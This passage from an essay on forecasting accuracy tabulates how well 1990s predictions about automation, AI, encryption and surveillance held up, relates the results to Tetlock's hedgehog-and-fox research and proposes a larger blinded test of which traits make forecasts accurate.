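| Rifkin: bank tellers and secretaries mostly disappear | Did not materialize | Yes | Incentives | No | 3 | Yes |
| Brain: automation eliminates five million retail jobs | Did not materialize | Yes | Incentives | No | 3 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky: his team's AI passes the human level | Did not materialize | No | Breakthrough | Yes | 4 | Yes |
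| May: encryption stops governments from taxing trade | Did not materialize | Yes | Neither | Yes | 3 | No |
| Sale: industrial civilization collapses | Did not materialize | No | Neither | No | 3 | Yes |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. Moravec's claim needed decades of technical progress, but it counts as resting on incentives because competition among chipmakers kept prices falling. Yudkowsky was working on the kind of AI he predicted, though nobody can have first-hand knowledge of a machine that doesn't exist. May's claim and Vinge's claim about enhancing people had no dates, but they count as failures because events have clearly gone against both.

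### Counting the traits

| Trait | Among the 7 successes | Among the 7 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on something already working | 6 | 4 |
| Rested on organizations' incentives | 5 | 2 |
| Author had first-hand knowledge | 5 | 2 |
| Needed no more than two things to go right | 7 | 0 |
| Had a date | 2 | 5 |

With so few claims, most of these gaps could be luck. Even if a trait had nothing to do with accuracy, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 would occur about 29% of the time.

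The number of conditions a prediction depends on perfectly separates the accurate essays from the others, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. But this is also the easiest trait to get wrong, because anyone who knows that a prediction failed can see where it went wrong and will count those places as conditions. Agre's claim could also be split further, into cheap scanners, wireless networks, workers who put up with the tracking and laws that allow it. The most trustworthy counts use conditions the writers stated themselves. Sale named his three disasters, and Joy described the steps he expected to lead to assemblers.

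Predictions with dates failed more often, but that doesn't mean setting a date makes writers less accurate, because an undated prediction has unlimited time to come true. Weld and Etzioni's warning took about thirty years to come true, so it would have counted as a failure if they had set a twenty-year deadline.

Writing about technology that already worked helped less than one might expect. Cash machines, automated checkouts and encryption all existed when Rifkin, Brain and May made their predictions, and all three spread. The predictions failed in reasoning from what the technology could do to how it would affect the job market or governments. Shops installed automated checkouts, for example, but kept about as many staff.

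Incentives look more useful, and the exceptions help explain why. Rifkin and Brain were right that companies had an incentive to buy the machines, but that is different from an incentive to dismiss everyone whose tasks the machines can do. Weld and Etzioni's claim proved correct even though it depended on a breakthrough, probably because they didn't predict when it would come. They described what a capable agent would do if somebody built one without safeguards.

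Joy's claim about networks and Vinge's about competition came true only in part. If both are counted as failures, the same traits still stand out. Incentives and first-hand knowledge each appear in four of the five successes and three of the nine failures.

### The kind of claim

Subject separates the accurate claims from the failed ones more neatly than most of the five traits do. Agre, Sharkey, Kurzweil and, on competition, Vinge made claims about what organizations would do with machines, and all four claims came true at least in part. Rifkin, Brain, May and Sale made claims about how a whole economy or society would change, and all four of those claims failed.

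This pattern became visible only after the table was filled in, so it needs support from other evidence. Clarke's and Gandy's warnings about record-keeping, which are not in the table, fit it well. So does an older and larger comparison, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976). It checked predictions Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

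A forecast's accuracy also depends on its field. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that fewer than half arrived on time, and that accuracy varied widely among nine fields of technology. Kahn and Wiener wrote the whole list, so differences between forecasters can't explain that variation.

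### Did any group do better?

In the table, the transhumanists were right about three of five claims, the techno-critics about two of three, and the activists, counting Rifkin and Sale, about one of three. The other three claims come from writers outside these groups.

These differences mostly disappear among claims of the same kind. The four correct claims about organizations came from two transhumanists, a techno-critic and an activist. The activists' two wrong claims were both about the whole economy or society, and Brain and May did no better with claims of that kind. The transhumanists' claims failed when they depended on a breakthrough, and so did Joy's.

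The table is also unfair to two of the groups. It leaves out the transhumanists' boldest claims, about superhuman machines, because the predicted dates haven't passed. It also can't reflect harm that activists helped to prevent, as in the Clipper chip fight.

### Two writers compared with themselves

Comparing two claims by the same person removes some of the differences between writers, since the author's intelligence and temperament stay the same.

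Joy knew networks firsthand, having put Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system on the internet for the Pentagon's research agency. He was right about most self-copying programs, though he underestimated the harm the worst could do. He relied on what physicists told him about nanotechnology.

Joy did know computer chips, having helped design three families of microprocessor. Until 1999 he had thought that Moore's law might hold only until about 2010. Then the news about molecular circuits that won him over to nanotechnology also led him to expect that these circuits would keep up that pace, or beat it, for another thirty years. Silicon lasted longer than he first estimated, but molecular circuits never replaced it.

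Joy was therefore more accurate about the subject he knew. But his claims about networks and nanotechnology differ in every column of the table, so comparing them can't show that his knowledge made him more accurate. He also underestimated the danger from networks, which he had lived with for years, and overestimated the danger from nanotechnology, which he had mostly read and heard about.

Vinge's two claims make a cleaner comparison. Both relied on something already happening, neither had a date, and he had no special knowledge of arms races or brain surgery. The main difference is that the claim about arms races depended on incentives and the one about brain surgery depended on a breakthrough, though the second claim also needed one more thing to go right.

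In 1993, Vinge reasonably thought it would be easier to build on human minds than to start by "figuring out what we really are" and then build machines to match. Developers later trained capable machines without figuring that out. He also saw how hard it would be to connect brains to computers surgically. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would need "an enormous web of electrodes", placed with great precision. His claim about competition didn't depend on solving a problem like that, only on companies continuing to want an advantage. They have, although OpenAI's two short pauses show that they can stop for a while.

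### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years on a much larger study of what makes forecasters accurate. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from them, on subjects both inside and outside their fields. Other accounts give about 28,000, apparently because they count each question once instead of counting its three possible answers separately.

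Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, explains the method:

1. Each question offered three outcomes. For example, a country's economy might grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more.
2. The expert shared ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each one seemed.
3. Tetlock scored calibration, which is good if things the expert calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.
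4. He also scored discrimination, which is good if the expert gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

Someone who always gives the average rate can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, which is why he needed both scores.

Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) includes an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner that sums up the results. The average expert did slightly better than someone who rated all three outcomes equally likely, but slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. The experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy, but their qualifications and political views did not. Tetlock called people who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and people who combined many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". The foxes were more accurate. According to Collins, when events surprised them,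 foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, and hedgehogs by 19%.

In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs do especially badly on long-range forecasts, and that knowing more makes them worse because they use what they know to defend increasingly extreme predictions. This complicates the table's result on first-hand knowledge, since knowledge may help only people who are willing to change their minds.

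Of the period's writers, Kurzweil most clearly relied on one big idea, the law of accelerating returns, which worked well for computer chips but badly for life expectancy. Agre had one big idea too, but he mainly applied it to record-keeping, where it fit. Vinge relied less on a single idea than his reputation suggests, because he described four routes to superhuman intelligence and the signs that would prove him wrong.

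The economist John Cochrane, a hedgehog himself, defended hedgehogs. According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), he argued that nobody can do well at the forecasts Tetlock studied, but that hedgehogs are good at conditional forecasts, such as what a large stimulus would do to the economy. Some of the period's best warnings, including Weld and Etzioni's, were conditional. Hedgehogs might therefore be better at explaining how a machine could go wrong than at predicting when anyone will build it.

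Tetlock also found that hedgehogs make more than their share of the spectacular correct predictions, although they are wrong more often overall. Winston Churchill saw early how dangerous Nazi Germany was, but he also fiercely opposed self-government for India and once compared Gandhi to Hitler. People remember the first judgment much better than the second. For the same reason, a list of prophetic essays from the 1990s will contain too many writers who were certain and happened to be right.

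Pessimism didn't help either. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) reported that pessimists and optimists did equally well, which fits the table, where no group clearly did best.

Most of Tetlock's questions covered no more than the next five years, while the essays covered decades. In a small follow-up closer to the essays' timescale, he asked specialists and other forecasters in 1988 and 1997 which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022, using an error score from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1 for the worst possible ones.

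| Subject | Specialists' error | Others' error |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists made better forecasts than non-specialists about nuclear weapons, but not about borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that their advantage on nuclear weapons grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. Over 25 years, given a random country that acquired nuclear weapons and a random one that didn't, specialists had a 97% chance of rating the first as more likely to do so, compared with 89% for non-specialists.

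This may be because a nuclear weapon takes years of visible work, so a specialist can study a program that already exists, while a sudden war may move a border. If so, it would support the idea that first-hand knowledge helps most when the mechanism is already working. But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers present their results as a starting point.

### Luu and deep knowledge

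Luu, who scored Kurzweil's predictions at 7%, reached a similar conclusion about big ideas from very different material. He found that poor predictors applied a favorite idea to subjects they understood only at the level of "cocktail party" conversation, and seldom studied their own mistakes. Better predictors knew their subjects in detail. His examples of these were the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of a set of 2004 predictions right on a strict reading, and the Microsoft executives whose internal memos in the 1990s described the future of the web.

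One of the failed predictions Luu discusses shows how knowledge can help. The futurist Patrick Dixon predicted in 1998 that phone calls would become so cheap that companies would stop recording individual calls. But a record of who called whom takes up very little space, and storage was getting cheaper. Anyone who had worked out the cost could have seen that companies would keep the records, and the Snowden documents later confirmed that they did so on a large scale.

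But Luu acknowledges that he chose the accurate predictors from memory, because everyone on his original list of futurists had done badly. His comparison therefore can't show how many equally knowledgeable people were wrong. One was Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who was sure that the iPhone would never win a significant share of the market. In Wise's comparison, which is a better test of expertise in general, accuracy was at best weakly related to technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Deep knowledge probably prevents some bad predictions, like Dixon's, without being enough to produce good ones.

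### A fairer test

Fourteen claims from well-known essays, chosen and sorted with the outcomes in view, can suggest explanations but can't confirm them. A better test would start from statements that nobody selected for being right. Elon University's *Early 1990s Database* is a good source, because it lets users search by topic, year and the speaker's expertise. The test could work like this:

1. Draw 500 statements at random from the database's entries on privacy, employment and intelligent agents. The database stops in 1995, so add a similar sample from magazines published between 1996 and 2009.
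2. Remove the authors' names and reword any famous phrases.
3. Have one group of people record the five traits, using only material published before each statement. They should count only the conditions that the statement itself mentions.
4. Have a second group, who can't see the traits, grade the mechanism, actor and harm separately. Give every undated statement the same deadline, such as twenty years.
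5. Compare the results with a simple rule, as Tetlock did, such as predicting that whatever was happening at the time would continue.

The sample has to be large because the real differences may be small. Suppose statements with a certain trait come true 50% of the time and the rest 35% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, a test would need about 170 gradable statements of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many statements will be too vague to grade, and the graders should report how many they set aside. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* warns that imprecise wording can make old forecasts difficult or impossible to judge.

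The database averages about four statements per person, so one could also compare statements by the same person for hundreds of people, as with Joy and Vinge. If the same people were usually more accurate about incentives than about breakthroughs, differences in talent could not explain the gap.

Hiding the names would not completely remove hindsight bias, because everyone involved would still know how the internet turned out. The only complete remedy is to record the traits of new warnings now, with a date and a probability for each, and wait to see which come true.
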